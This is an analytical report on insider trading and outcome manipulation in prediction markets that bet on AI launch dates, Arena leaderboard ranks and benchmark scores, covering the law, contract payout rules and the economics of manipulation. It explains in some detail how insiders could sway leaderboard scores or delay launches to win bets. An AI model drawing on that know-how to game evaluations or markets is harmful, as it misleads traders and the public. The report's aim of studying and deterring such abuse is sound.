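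The next day the CFTC approved its final rule on which contracts are against the public interest. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, explains that the rule sets up a two-step review for contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. The agency first determines whether the contract's payout depends on one of these activities. If it does, the agency then decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication. Contracts on launch dates and benchmark scores fall outside all five categories. A contract on whether an AI agent will carry out a cyberattack might fall within one, since its result would depend on a crime.

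Bills in Congress mostly target public officials and sports. Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill in January 2026 that would stop federal officials and staff from trading contracts on government action when they have, or could obtain through their jobs, material non-public information. In March, Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis proposed removing sports and casino-style contracts from CFTC-regulated exchanges. Neither bill would affect an engineer at a private AI company who bets on a launch.

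The states could bring about more change. Many regard prediction markets as unlicensed gambling, and some have tried to shut them down. The federal government has gone to court to stop those states. The United States and CFTC's *Complaint* (2026) against Minnesota, filed in May, relies on the CFTC's "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures, options and swaps on federally regulated exchanges, and the government has made the same claim against Wisconsin.

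Judges disagree about whether states can regulate sports contracts on prediction markets. The federal appeals court that covers New Jersey let stand an injunction that keeps the state from regulating Kalshi's sports contracts. In June a federal judge in Michigan saw little difference between sports contracts and ordinary sports betting, according to Law360's *Mich. Judge Opens Door For Prediction Market Enforcement*. In July another federal judge refused to stop New York from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, according to Law360's *Kalshi Loses Bid To Block NY Gambling Law Enforcement*. New York's attorney general sued Polymarket in September, calling it an illegal gambling operation.

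Most of these disputes are about sport, but the states' main argument is that the contracts are not swaps. If the Supreme Court accepted that argument broadly, Rule 180.1 would no longer cover many event contracts, and insider betting on them would be left to wire fraud prosecutions, state gambling laws and the exchanges' own rules.

### Britain and the European Union

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bars anyone who holds inside information about a financial instrument from trading it, even if the trade breaches no duty to anyone. Someone who finds a confidential document on a train is therefore covered if they know, or ought to know, that it contains inside information. The UK kept a version of these rules after leaving the EU. However, a bet on a model's launch is unlikely to count as a financial instrument under either system, and several European countries treat prediction markets as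 gambling.

Britain can prosecute such bets under the Gambling Act 2005, which makes cheating at gambling a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the cheat won. In April 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people over bets on the date of the 2024 general election, which some people close to the prime minister allegedly knew in advance. An election date is much like an AI launch date, because a few people choose it and others learn it before the public does. The trials are due to start in 2027 and should help to show whether betting on a confidential date counts as cheating under the Act.

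### Four traders

The US rules produce quite different results for people who might place the same bet.

| Trader | Fraud law | Exchange rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lab engineer who knows the launch date | Probably illegal | Forbidden |
| Evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement | Probably illegal, depending on the wording | Forbidden |
| Evaluator with no agreement, using their own results | Probably legal | Forbidden if the results are material and unpublished, or decide the contract |
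| Lab trading on its own plans | Probably legal if it misleads nobody | Forbidden |

The lab engineer has the weakest legal position, and passing the date to a friend would not improve it much. In cases about shares, courts treat a person who gives a friend or relative a secret to trade on as if that person had made the trade and handed over the profits. They would probably apply the same reasoning to swaps. The friend would also be liable if they knew that the engineer was breaking a duty.

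An evaluator who tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement is in much the same position as O'Hagan, but the wording of the agreement may matter. In 2009 a Texas judge dismissed an insider trading case against the investor Mark Cuban because he had agreed to keep a company's news secret but not to refrain from trading on it. An appeals court revived the case a year later, and a jury cleared him in 2013. AI companies can avoid a similar dispute by having evaluators promise not to disclose the information or use it for themselves.

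Suppose instead that an evaluator pays for ordinary access to a public model, runs a new test and finds that the model beats all its competitors. Misappropriation does not cover buying contracts before publishing the result, because nobody entrusted the evaluator with it. The trade is like a stock analyst trading on original research. The answer changes if the evaluator is an employee and the result belongs to the employer, or if the evaluator publishes a false score to move the price. Staff at a federal testing body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, face a stricter rule, because the Commodity Exchange Act separately forbids federal employees to use non-public government information for personal gain. Van Dyke is charged under that ban as well.

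A lab that trades for itself has the strongest legal position, though its conduct may be the hardest to excuse. It may not use secrets that a partner gave it in confidence, and if its shares are publicly traded, it must also consider what it owes its shareholders. Otherwise, the main obstacle is the exchange's rule against trading by those who control the event. The lab could even permit its engineers to bet on its launches. That would remove the deception that misappropriation requires, so only the exchange's rules would protect the people on the other side of the bet.

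## How could an insider change the AI result being bet on?

Polymarket regularly lists contracts on which company will have the "best AI model" at the end of a month. These contracts pay out according to the ranking on Arena, a public leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) on which users compare models' answers. Staff at AI companies and at Arena can affect that ranking in several ways. They can affect some other outcomes, such as launch dates, much more easily.

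### How the "best AI model" contracts pay out

The rules have changed over time. Under the terms reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, the winner was the company whose model had the highest Arena score at noon Eastern time on 31 January 2026. If two companies had tied, the one whose name came first alphabetically would have won.

By June, Polymarket's rules compared models by rank before score. *Best AI model on June 20?* uses each model's rank in Arena's overall text table at noon. If models share a rank, the one with the higher score wins, counting any decimals that Arena's table rounds off. Alphabetical order settles any remaining tie. *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* applies the same steps to companies.

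The terms can also specify whether to use "style control", a statistical adjustment for the effect of an answer's length and formatting on votes. The January and June contracts used the table without it. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?* describes a November 2025 contract that used Arena's default setting, which has style control on. On the same day, a model that writes long, neatly formatted answers could rank first without style control and lower with it.

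The amounts traded vary widely. Trading in the January 2026 contracts totaled $29.0 million. A contract on whether Anthropic would lead at the end of June had attracted $1.85 million, according to Polymarket, while the one for 20 June had attracted about $8,000 from 105 traders. The large totals are a poor guide to how much an insider could win. In January, $14.8 million of the trading was on Meituan and Mistral, which both lost, and only $1.7 million was on Google, which won.

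Nobody can add a model to the 20 June contract after it opens. If a company had then released a better version and it had taken first place, the contract would have paid people who had bought "Other". Someone who knew about the release beforehand could have bought "Other" instead of a named model.

### How votes become a score

An Arena user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Arena scores the models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates all the scores together from the record of who beat whom, because a simple average of wins would favour models that had faced weak opponents. If two models have scores A and B, the chance that a voter prefers the first is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), leaving ties aside. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a four-point lead wins 50.6%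 of the time.

The gaps between the top models are often only a few points. In the week to 15 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 points and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1522, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Carbon's score was based on 4,273 votes and had a margin of error of plus or minus 10 points. Against opponents of similar strength, changing about 25 of those votes from losses to wins would raise its score by four points. IT之家 reported that in July the top three models, all from Anthropic, had 1505, 1504 and 1503 points.

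IT之家 counts models as tied when the difference between them is within the margin of error. The contracts can't, because one side has to win the dollar. They pay in full on differences that may be pure chance, so a very small change in a score can be enough to decide the result. When one company holds several of the top places, the outcome of a contract on companies is harder to change than that of a contract on models. A week later, Carbon was seven points ahead of Argon but 16 ahead of the best model from Meta, according to IT之家.

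Arena's staff also decide when a model appears on the leaderboard. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which sets out Arena's rules as of April 2026, restricts the leaderboard to models that the public can use now or soon. Arena lists a model once its rating "stabilizes", which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. If a strong new model has 1,500 votes on the 30th of the month, whoever judges whether its rating is stable may decide the outcome of a contract that pays out on the 31st.

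### What a changed result is worth

Suppose a trader buys 100,000 contracts at 40 cents each, for $40,000, and each contract pays $1 if it wins. If the chance of winning is 40%, the trader can expect to break even. If the trader can do something that raises the chance to 90%, the expected payout rises from $40,000 to $90,000, so the act is worth $50,000. Nechepurenko's formula calculates the value of influencing an event in this way, by multiplying the number of contracts by the change in probability.

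From that amount he subtracts the cost of the act, the expected cost of detection and punishment, and the cost of moving the price while buying. The last cost can be large. If the trader's own purchases raised the average price to 50 cents, the expected profit would fall to $40,000. Nobody could have built such a position on the 20 June contract, which had $8,000 of trading in total. Kalshi's limit of $25,000 per member on its GPT-4.5 contract would have allowed 62,500 contracts at 40 cents, and the same act would have been worth $31,250.

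Nechepurenko shows that borrowed money can make interference profitable when it wasn't before, because the trader can hold more contracts while the cost of interfering stays the same. The effect weakens if larger positions are more likely to attract attention.

For most employees, the main deterrent is the risk of losing their job. Someone who earns $400,000 a year and would lose two years' pay if caught has $800,000 at risk. Considering only money, a $50,000 gain would be worth the risk if the chance of being caught were below about 6%. The threat of prosecution lowers that figure, and most people would refuse however small the chance of being caught. But a large company has thousands of employees, and one willing employee is enough to change the result.

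Owning shares in the company gives an insider some reason not to change the result when doing so would hurt the company. If an engineer owns $2 million of shares, a 2.5% fall in their value would cancel out a $50,000 gain from the bet. Delaying a launch by a few days would rarely reduce a large AI company's value that much. An engineer with $200,000 of shares would break even only if they fell by 25%, and an outside evaluator or contractor may own none.

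The company hardly needs a bet as a motive, because first place on a well-known leaderboard is worth far more to it in publicity and sales than $50,000. Betting adds danger mostly because it pays individuals to do things their company wouldn't want.

### Betting on delay and failure

Delaying a launch is much easier than making a model win. Suppose a launch depends on ten people who each have an independent 99% chance of finishing their part on time. The chance that all ten finish on time is about 90%. One of them can raise it to about 91% by guaranteeing their own part, or reduce it to zero by deliberately finishing late. For somebody with 100,000 contracts that each pay $1, guaranteeing their part is worth about $900 if they bet on an on-time launch, while finishing late is worth about $90,000 if they bet against one.

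Even a whole company may struggle to improve its odds much. 吳 (2026) reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* that Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model in October 2026 and Anthropic a 23% chance. When Meta released its Muse Wonder models, its chance rose from about 1.5% to 3.5%. At those prices, a major release raised the value of 100,000 contracts on Meta by only about $2,000.

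A deliberate delay can also look like good work. An engineer who asks for one more safety test the day before a launch may be careful, or may have bet against the launch happening on time. AI companies want staff to raise concerns and would be unwise to demand proof of good motives each time. But if people suspected that some objections were motivated by bets, managers would have an excuse to dismiss honest ones. That would do far more harm than the losses of the traders on the other side, and it is the best reason to treat bets against a launch more severely than bets in favour of it.

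Delay can also affect rankings. Arena sometimes lists a model before its general release, on the condition that the company makes it public within two weeks of the score. If the company misses that deadline, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate the public version. Arena also removes a newly launched model if the company withdraws access within 30 days.

Other contracts depend on details that a company might barely notice. In June 2026 Polymarket listed at least four contracts on whether Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model would enter the leaderboard with a score of at least 1520, 1530, 1540 or 1550. Together they attracted about $500,000. The thresholds were ten points apart, a gap no larger than Carbon's margin of error after its first 4,273 votes. As with the rigged pitches in baseball, an insider could deliberately lower the model's score by a few points without doing their employer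 much harm.

The timing of a release also matters for these contracts. Polymarket's contract on the next xAI model uses the score at noon on the day after release, or the first score to appear after that. Early scores are based on fewer votes, so they vary more. Whoever chooses the release date can therefore partly influence how much chance affects the score, but not whether it raises or lowers the score.

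### Can companies raise their own scores?

The best evidence comes from a dispute over private testing. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million Arena comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, then publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4.

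Picking the best of many tests inflates the score even if the versions are all equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each receive a score with a standard error of five points, which is roughly what a margin of plus or minus 10 implies. The highest scorer will look about ten points better than it is. If the versions really do differ, choosing the highest scorer also gets the company a better model, at least by Arena voters' preferences.

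LMArena estimated in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the artificial gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It rejected a figure of more than 100 points because that came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores, which seems a fair objection. But 11 points is more than the seven that separated the top two models in late November 2026, and a contract that settles soon after a launch may pay out before the gain has faded.

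The two sides also disagreed about favouritism. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that benefited a few large companies. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many models as LMArena's systems could handle. It also said it had helped Cohere, the AI company where most of the paper's authors worked, to test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had submitted private versions specifically for the study and had not done so before, so this is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems. Both sides had a stake in the argument, because Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges, and Arena depends on people trusting its rankings.

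Access to Arena's data may be another advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% in an experiment, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data can help with similar questions, but not how much it would improve a model's ranking on Arena itself.

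Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest case of a company gaining from a difference between the model people voted on and the one it released. In April 2025 Meta entered a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on Arena. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results, added Meta's public release, and promised to change its policies. Nobody has shown that betting played a part, and Meta had plenty of other reasons to want a high score.

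To address that problem, Arena now requires a company that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different. A company also can't stop the test of a model that is already public, even if the votes go badly.

The rules on private testing changed less. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private result and to set a limit, such as three versions at a time. Arena still lets companies test several versions, sends them the results privately and states no fixed limit. But it marks the score of any privately tested model as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. This rule covers more companies than the plan in Arena's 2025 reply, which applied only to those testing more than ten versions at once. However, the plan required 2,000 new votes,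 while the current rules only require "enough". The terms of the 20 June contract don't exclude preliminary scores, so a preliminary score could determine who gets paid.

Private testing also gives staff inside information about how an unreleased model compares with the public ones.

### Manipulation of Bitcoin contracts

The strongest evidence that traders will change a result to win a bet concerns Bitcoin, not AI. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A trader with a bet on the contract could profit by buying or selling Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to move the price.

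They compared the contract's trades from 12 February to 8 April 2026 with trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract launched, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The rise was much larger when the bet was still close. Part of the price movement then reversed within ten seconds, which suggests it didn't reflect real news about Bitcoin.

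The researchers classed the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. Sides that Polymarket traders had given at least a 90% chance lost 34% of the time when late orders in those periods went against them, compared with 1% of the time in normal periods.

Dai and colleagues estimated that 821 wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost about $0.6 million. These figures are less certain than the trading pattern because the researchers identified the manipulators partly by their profits in those periods, so some of the 821 may just have been lucky.

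In August 2026 Polymarket stopped settling the contract on a single price and began using an average, which soon covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the result only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets that met the same test had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. Over the same length of time afterwards, they made $8,000. Wallets that had won by luck would have done worse the second time anyway, so the fall probably overstates the effect of the change. Stronger evidence is that late pushes against the favourite no longer won more often than in normal periods.

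The same change could help with AI rankings. If a contract used the average of 30 daily rankings, each day's ranking would count for only a thirtieth of the result, so an insider would gain little by getting a model listed a day early. Averaging would help less against lasting changes, such as a company tuning its model to please voters.

Launch contracts need payouts that change gradually with the launch date. Most pay $1 or nothing depending on whether the launch meets a deadline, so a slip from the 30th to the 1st can change the payout on 100,000 contracts by $100,000. If the payout instead fell by a thirtieth of a dollar for each day of delay, the same slip would change it by about $3,300. An insider would have to delay the launch for weeks to make much money, and colleagues would be more likely to ask why. However, these contracts would be harder to explain to the public, and exchanges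 may find them harder to sell.

### Which outcomes can one person control?

As of early December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have changed an AI launch, ranking or test score to win a bet. The OpenAI dismissal and the charges against Michele Spagnuolo were about using secret information, not changing a result. This is only mildly reassuring, because software is often late for innocent reasons and a deliberate delay would look much the same.

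The outcomes below run roughly from the easiest for one insider to control to the hardest.

| Outcome | What one insider could do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | Delay it, in many different jobs | Colleagues may notice a long delay |
| Product name | Choose or change it, if senior enough | Few people have the authority |
| Leaderboard rank | Hold back or weaken a model, or affect when it appears | Public votes and rivals' releases |
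| Benchmark score | Change the test's settings or hold back the result | Others may be able to repeat the test |
| Long-run capability | Very little | Progress at many companies |

Product names are unusual because changing one takes almost no effort or expense and harms nobody except traders. Anyone at OpenAI with the final say on whether "Astra" would be called GPT-6 could have decided the outcome of one of Kalshi's September contracts. Exchanges could remove the temptation by defining models according to what they do or where they fit in a company's product range, though people would dispute those definitions too.

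Whether a rank or a benchmark score is easier to change depends on the insider's job. A lab engineer has limited influence over either, while someone who runs a benchmark may have more control over its scores than Arena's staff have over public votes. Kalshi offers a contract on which company will lead LiveBench's coding table at 10 a.m. on 31 December 2026. In August, Anthropic led OpenAI on that table by 85.99 to 83.94, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't succeed by memorising the answers. This improves the test, but the few people who choose the new questions could change which company leads.

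Bets on long-run capability are the hardest for an insider to manipulate. If a contract asks whether any company's model will reach some level by 2030, an engineer who holds back one model is unlikely to change the result unless every rival is also behind. Manipulation becomes easier as the deadline approaches. If only one company is close to the threshold in the last week of 2029, the contract is in effect a bet on that company's launch date, and the few people who control that date can decide the outcome.

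## Would forecasts be better if insiders were allowed to trade?

Exchanges and prosecutors now pursue insiders who trade, but some economists think this is a mistake, because people with inside information could make prediction markets more accurate. Their argument is strongest for events that traders can't influence, and much weaker for AI launches and test scores, which some of the best-informed traders can change.

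### The case for insiders

The argument for letting insiders trade began with company shares. In 1966 the American legal scholar Henry Manne argued that insider trading moves share prices towards their true value sooner. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 and would be worth $60 if its good news were public. If insiders' purchases lift the price to $55 before the announcement, anyone who sells at that point for unrelated reasons gets $5 more per share. Manne also saw trading profits as a way to reward employees whose ideas make a company more valuable. Critics reply that the profits go to whoever hears the news, whether or not they helped create it.

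Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, think the case for allowing insider trading is stronger in prediction markets than in share markets. A share market raises money for companies and gives households somewhere to invest their savings, even when its prices are imprecise. An event contract finances nothing, so its main value to society is the forecast in its price. In the hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize was announced, the price of a contract on the winner rose from below 2 cents to well above 70 cents. Macey and Enriques think any leak was the Nobel organisers' problem and that the market worked as it should.

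Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University whose work shaped modern prediction markets, is blunter about insiders. "You want them trading," he said in April 2026, as quoted in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (Roytburg, 2026). Hanson accepts that organisations may use contracts to protect their secrets, but he doesn't think everyone else should have to help protect them. He would give traders the same freedom to dig up secrets that society gives journalists. By his logic, a law that stops officials from trading should also stop them from talking to reporters.

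For AI, the best version of this argument is that the public might learn about problems a company hides. Suppose a company keeps saying its model will launch this month, while its engineers know a failed safety test has made that unlikely. If the engineers could trade freely, the price of a contract on the launch might fall from 60 cents to 15, and customers and regulators would see that something was wrong. But they wouldn't know what, since a shortage of chips could have the same effect on the price. A whistleblower who reported the failed test would give regulators much more to act on.

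Insiders also make more money if their trades don't move the price. The suspicious bets on Nicolás Maduro's removal had no significant effect on the price, according to Macey and Enriques, so the public learned almost nothing from them. This was probably fortunate, because a sudden jump might have warned Maduro about the raid.

Prediction markets seem to be fairly accurate without insiders. Macey and Enriques cite Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who studied all trades on Polymarket and attribute most of its accuracy to about 3% of accounts. These accounts traded in an average of 78 markets each, far more than one person is likely to have secrets about. The researchers flagged only 967 of about 1.72 million accounts as likely insiders, and those accounts made up 0.2% of trading volume. Their method relies partly on strong track records, so it would miss many people who bet on one secret and stop.

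Macey and Enriques use these figures to argue that insider trading is too rare to need a broader ban. But if it is that rare, it can't be the reason most of these markets are accurate. Markets on AI launches may be an exception, because there is little public evidence about the exact date.

### What the exchanges say

The chief executives of both main exchanges have spoken on both sides of this argument. In a 2025 CBS interview, Anderson Cooper suggested to Polymarket's Shayne Coplan that prediction markets rely on people with inside information. Coplan agreed and said that people "having an edge to the market is a good thing", according to *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem*. In March 2026, Polymarket published its rules against trading on misappropriated information. Two months later, Coplan told a Harvard audience that fears of game-fixing and insider trading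 were "outlandish and baseless", according to Webull's *Polymarket Founder Says Insider Trading Fears Are 'Outlandish And Baseless'*.

Polymarket also gave $25,000 towards Insider Finder, the tool that flagged the $40,000 bet on OpenAI's browser. The New York Times called Polymarket's public statements on misconduct "sometimes contradictory", in a passage reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Dozens of Polymarket Bets Show Signs of Insider Trading, The Times Finds* (2026).

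Kalshi's Tarek Mansour said on a podcast that "we are being a bit too restrictive right now" about trading on non-public information. But in January 2026 he supported Ritchie Torres's bill against insider trading by officials and said Kalshi already banned it, according to Axios' *Kalshi prediction market CEO* (2026). By April he was saying that insider trading "should absolutely be banned" (Semafor's *Kalshi CEO expects US DOJ to prosecute insider trading cases*). Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

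Congress and prosecutors were watching both companies in 2026, which gave them good reason to sound strict, so their statements are weak evidence about what makes forecasts accurate. But Mansour did give an economic argument. Briefly's *Kalshi CEO details measures blocking insider trading* quotes him as saying that people stop trading when they think a market is unfair, and then "the market dies".

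### How insiders drive out other traders

The mechanism behind Mansour's argument is adverse selection, in which people with better information accept an offer mainly when it is a bad deal for whoever made it.

Suppose a market maker, a trader who continually offers both sides of a contract, thinks a launch has a 60% chance of happening on time. If nobody knew more, the market maker could sell Yes at 60 cents and No at 40 and break even. Suppose instead that 10% of customers are insiders who always buy the winning side, while the rest choose a side at random. The market maker has to charge about 65 cents for Yes and 45 for No to cover the losses to insiders. If insiders make up 30% of customers, the prices rise to about 74 and 55, and ordinary customers pay roughly 15 cents too much for each contract. When some ordinary customers stop trading, insiders become a larger share of those who remain,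 so prices rise again and more people leave.

Macey and Enriques accept that insiders raise the cost of trading, but they think the harm is small. Higher trading costs in share markets make it more expensive for companies to raise money, whereas a recreational bettor who leaves a prediction market loses only some entertainment. Macey and Enriques would therefore just warn people what kind of market they are entering. Hanson gives his students the old poker advice that if they can't tell who the fool at the table is, they are the fool and should leave.

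The problem with this reply is that ordinary traders' losses pay for the forecasts. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that these traders supplied about 70% of the trading, and that their losses funded the profits of the skilled minority. If insiders took most of those profits on AI launches, outsiders would have less reason to study release patterns, and the price would be less accurate whenever no insider happened to trade.

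A sponsor could keep such a market going by covering the market maker's losses. *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2007) argues that prediction markets need only enough trading to attract a few people with relevant information, and that a subsidy can help attract them. But in a market on an AI launch, the sponsor would in effect be paying employees for their company's secrets.

### Secrets and delays

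Macey and Enriques make an exception for contracts on specific corporate events, such as mergers. They think these may deserve the same scrutiny as share trading, because insider trades can interfere with a company's plans. In the 1960s, insiders at the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur bought its shares while the company was trying to acquire land around an ore discovery. Such trades can alert landowners and raise the price of the land. Similarly, a sudden jump in the price of a contract on an AI launch could reveal the launch date to competitors.

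Letting staff trade would also give them a reason to keep information from colleagues. An engineer who finds a serious fault on Monday would normally tell the launch team that day. If they could bet on the launch, they might wait until Wednesday so they could buy more No contracts before anyone else knew. Legal scholars have long raised the same worry about managers who delay an announcement while they build up a position in their company's shares.

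Letting insiders trade could do real damage by discouraging casual conversation, through which useful information often spreads. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) studied an internal prediction market at Google and found strong correlations between the trades of people who sat within a few feet of each other. Those people were presumably talking to each other, and they might have talked less if each secret had been worth thousands of dollars.

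### When traders can change the event

Much of the research on whether prediction markets can resist manipulation is about people who try to move the price. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, added a manipulator to a standard mathematical model of informed trading. The manipulator wants the price to be close to a certain target, perhaps to influence a policy decision, and is willing to lose money to move it there. When the other traders are unsure what the target is, its average value doesn't affect prices. More uncertainty about the target can even make prices more accurate on average, because traders who find out the truth can profit from the manipulator's losses.

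Hanson explains in Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* that a manipulator who buys does push up the price at that moment. His claim is about the average over everything a manipulator might want. He concedes that the theory is no absolute guarantee, and in another Overcoming Bias discussion he notes that the model assumes risk-neutral traders, who care only about their average profit.

Laboratory results on manipulation are mixed. Hanson, Oprea and Porter found that informed traders often earned more when a manipulator took part, which offers some protection against manipulation. But Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded manipulators could still destroy a market's accuracy.

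*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market on a computer. The simulated bettors start with between $100 and $1,000, receive noisy information about public opinion and differ in how stubbornly they hold their views. The simulation then adds a "whale", a much richer bettor with a biased view of the odds. The whale moves the price only temporarily, by an amount that depends on its share of the money and the size of its bias. The effect is larger and lasts longer when other bettors learn slowly or follow the price.

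Traders cannot change the event in any of these studies. The simulated election moves at random whatever anyone bets, and Hanson and Oprea's manipulator cares about the price but cannot affect what the contract will be worth. In a laboratory, the experimenter normally decides the right answer. This matters because a manipulator who only pushes the price overpays for contracts, and other traders profit by correcting the price. But an engineer who buys No and then delays the launch makes the bet correct, so traders who bet against the engineer lose money.

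Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled this more dangerous case. Their traders work for a company and bet on an event such as finishing a project by its deadline. Each can also make the project more or less likely to succeed, at a personal cost. A trader keeps pushing the outcome until the cost of pushing slightly harder reaches

(π − p) / A

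where π is the trader's own estimate of the chance of success, p is the price and A measures how much the trader dislikes risk. If π is above p, the trader has bet on success and tries to help the project. If it is below p, the trader has bet on failure and tries to harm it. People who disagree more with the price push harder because they have larger bets.

Suppose two equally cautious traders put a project's chance of success at 40% and 20%. In this model the price settles at about 29 cents. The optimist's estimate is 11 points from the price and the pessimist's is 9, so the optimist works a little harder to make the project succeed than the pessimist does to make it fail. Most of their effort is wasted because it cancels out, but the project becomes slightly more likely to succeed. When the price is above 50 cents, the pessimist works harder instead. In both cases the chance of success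 moves closer to 50%, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

The model is not based on data, and Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that helping a project is as hard as harming it. Delaying an AI launch is usually far easier than speeding one up, so people betting on failure would probably have more effect than the model implies. The manipulation of Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts also shows that real traders will interfere with an outcome when doing so is cheap enough.

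Even Macey and Enriques would keep contracts off exchanges when traders can control the result. They compare such contracts to life insurance on a stranger, which courts refuse to recognise because the buyer would profit from the death. By this test, exchanges should probably drop contracts on AI launch dates and product names. They could keep contracts on what any company's models will be able to do by 2030, but insiders know less about those answers.

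### Markets inside companies

A company can also collect its employees' knowledge in a private market. By January 2008 Google had been doing this for two and a half years, and Cowgill and colleagues called it the largest corporate experiment of its kind they knew of. According to Hanson, ordinary employees traded in their free time on topics that interested them, and senior managers paid little attention to who won. He says such markets use play money.

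Cowgill and Zitzewitz's *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company, which an earlier version identified as Koch Industries. Internal markets have few traders and weak incentives, and some traders may have ulterior motives. The markets still beat the companies' expert forecasters, reducing the average squared error by up to 25%. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) lists sales, launch times and demand for product features among the subjects of such markets.

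The main bias at Google was optimism. New employees tended to take the optimistic side, and the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. Staff at an AI company might be similarly optimistic about their own launch dates, particularly if they own shares.

The companies closed these markets even though the markets were accurate, as Hanson pointed out in a comment reported by Information Transfer Economics (2015). His 2007 paper suggests this may be because middle managers gain influence from knowing things others don't, and a market price shares that knowledge with everyone who can see it.

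OpenAI and Anthropic have not published any account of running an internal market on their own launches or test scores. If they ran one, its price would be inside information. For example, if employees could see that the internal market put the chance of a launch this month at 95% while Polymarket put it at 60%, they would know to buy "yes" on Polymarket. Hanson raised the same problem with company shares, and noted that a firm can design a market that hides the overall forecast from its traders.

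### Keeping the information without the motive

Several arrangements would let insiders share what they know while giving them less reason to interfere.

| Arrangement | Why insiders would take part | What interference could earn them |
|---|---|---|
| Play money | Enjoyment and recognition | A better place in the rankings |
| Bets of up to $100 | A small profit | $150 on No contracts bought at 40 cents |
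| Large bets announced in advance | Whatever profit remains after the price reacts | The full payout on any bets they hold |
| Scored forecasts without money | Recognition for accuracy | A slightly better score |

Play-money markets have worked inside companies, but Hanson argues that public ones succeed only on topics people already enjoy predicting, such as which films will do well. AI launches are probably one such topic, since many people follow them closely.

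A prediction market can still forecast well when each trader may stake only a small amount. Smart and colleagues point out that much of the evidence for prediction markets' accuracy comes from exchanges with strict caps, such as PredictIt, which limited each trader to $3,500 per market as of 2025. Under that cap, an insider could still earn $5,250 by buying No at 40 cents and making sure that a launch is late, so the limit for insiders should be much lower. Nechepurenko adds that limits must cover linked accounts and related contracts together. Otherwise, an engineer could place the same bet many times.

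Hanson's compromise is to label some people as well-informed traders and make them announce each trade, perhaps an hour before dealing with ordinary traders. Other people could then adjust their prices first, so the public would get the information and the insider would keep less of the profit. This might work for a company trading openly on its own plans. It would be little use to an engineer acting without permission, since announcing a $10,000 bet against the launch would reveal the secret and probably get them fired. The rule also leaves a motive to interfere, because an engineer who already holds the contracts would still profit from a delayed launch.

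Scored forecasts look like the best option for AI companies. Each person gives a probability, and the organiser later squares the difference between that number and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and people get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe. An engineer who thinks a launch has a 90% chance of being on time can expect a score of 0.09 by saying 90%, but 0.18 by saying 60%.

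Forecasters have some motive to interfere even when no money is at stake. Someone who gave the launch a 10% chance of being on time will score 0.01 if it is late and 0.81 if it is on time, and lower scores are better. But if the company averages each person's scores over 100 questions, that launch changes the average by only 0.008. The company could also leave out the people who set the launch date, since it can ask them directly.

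## Who pays the people who evaluate AI models, and what keeps them independent?

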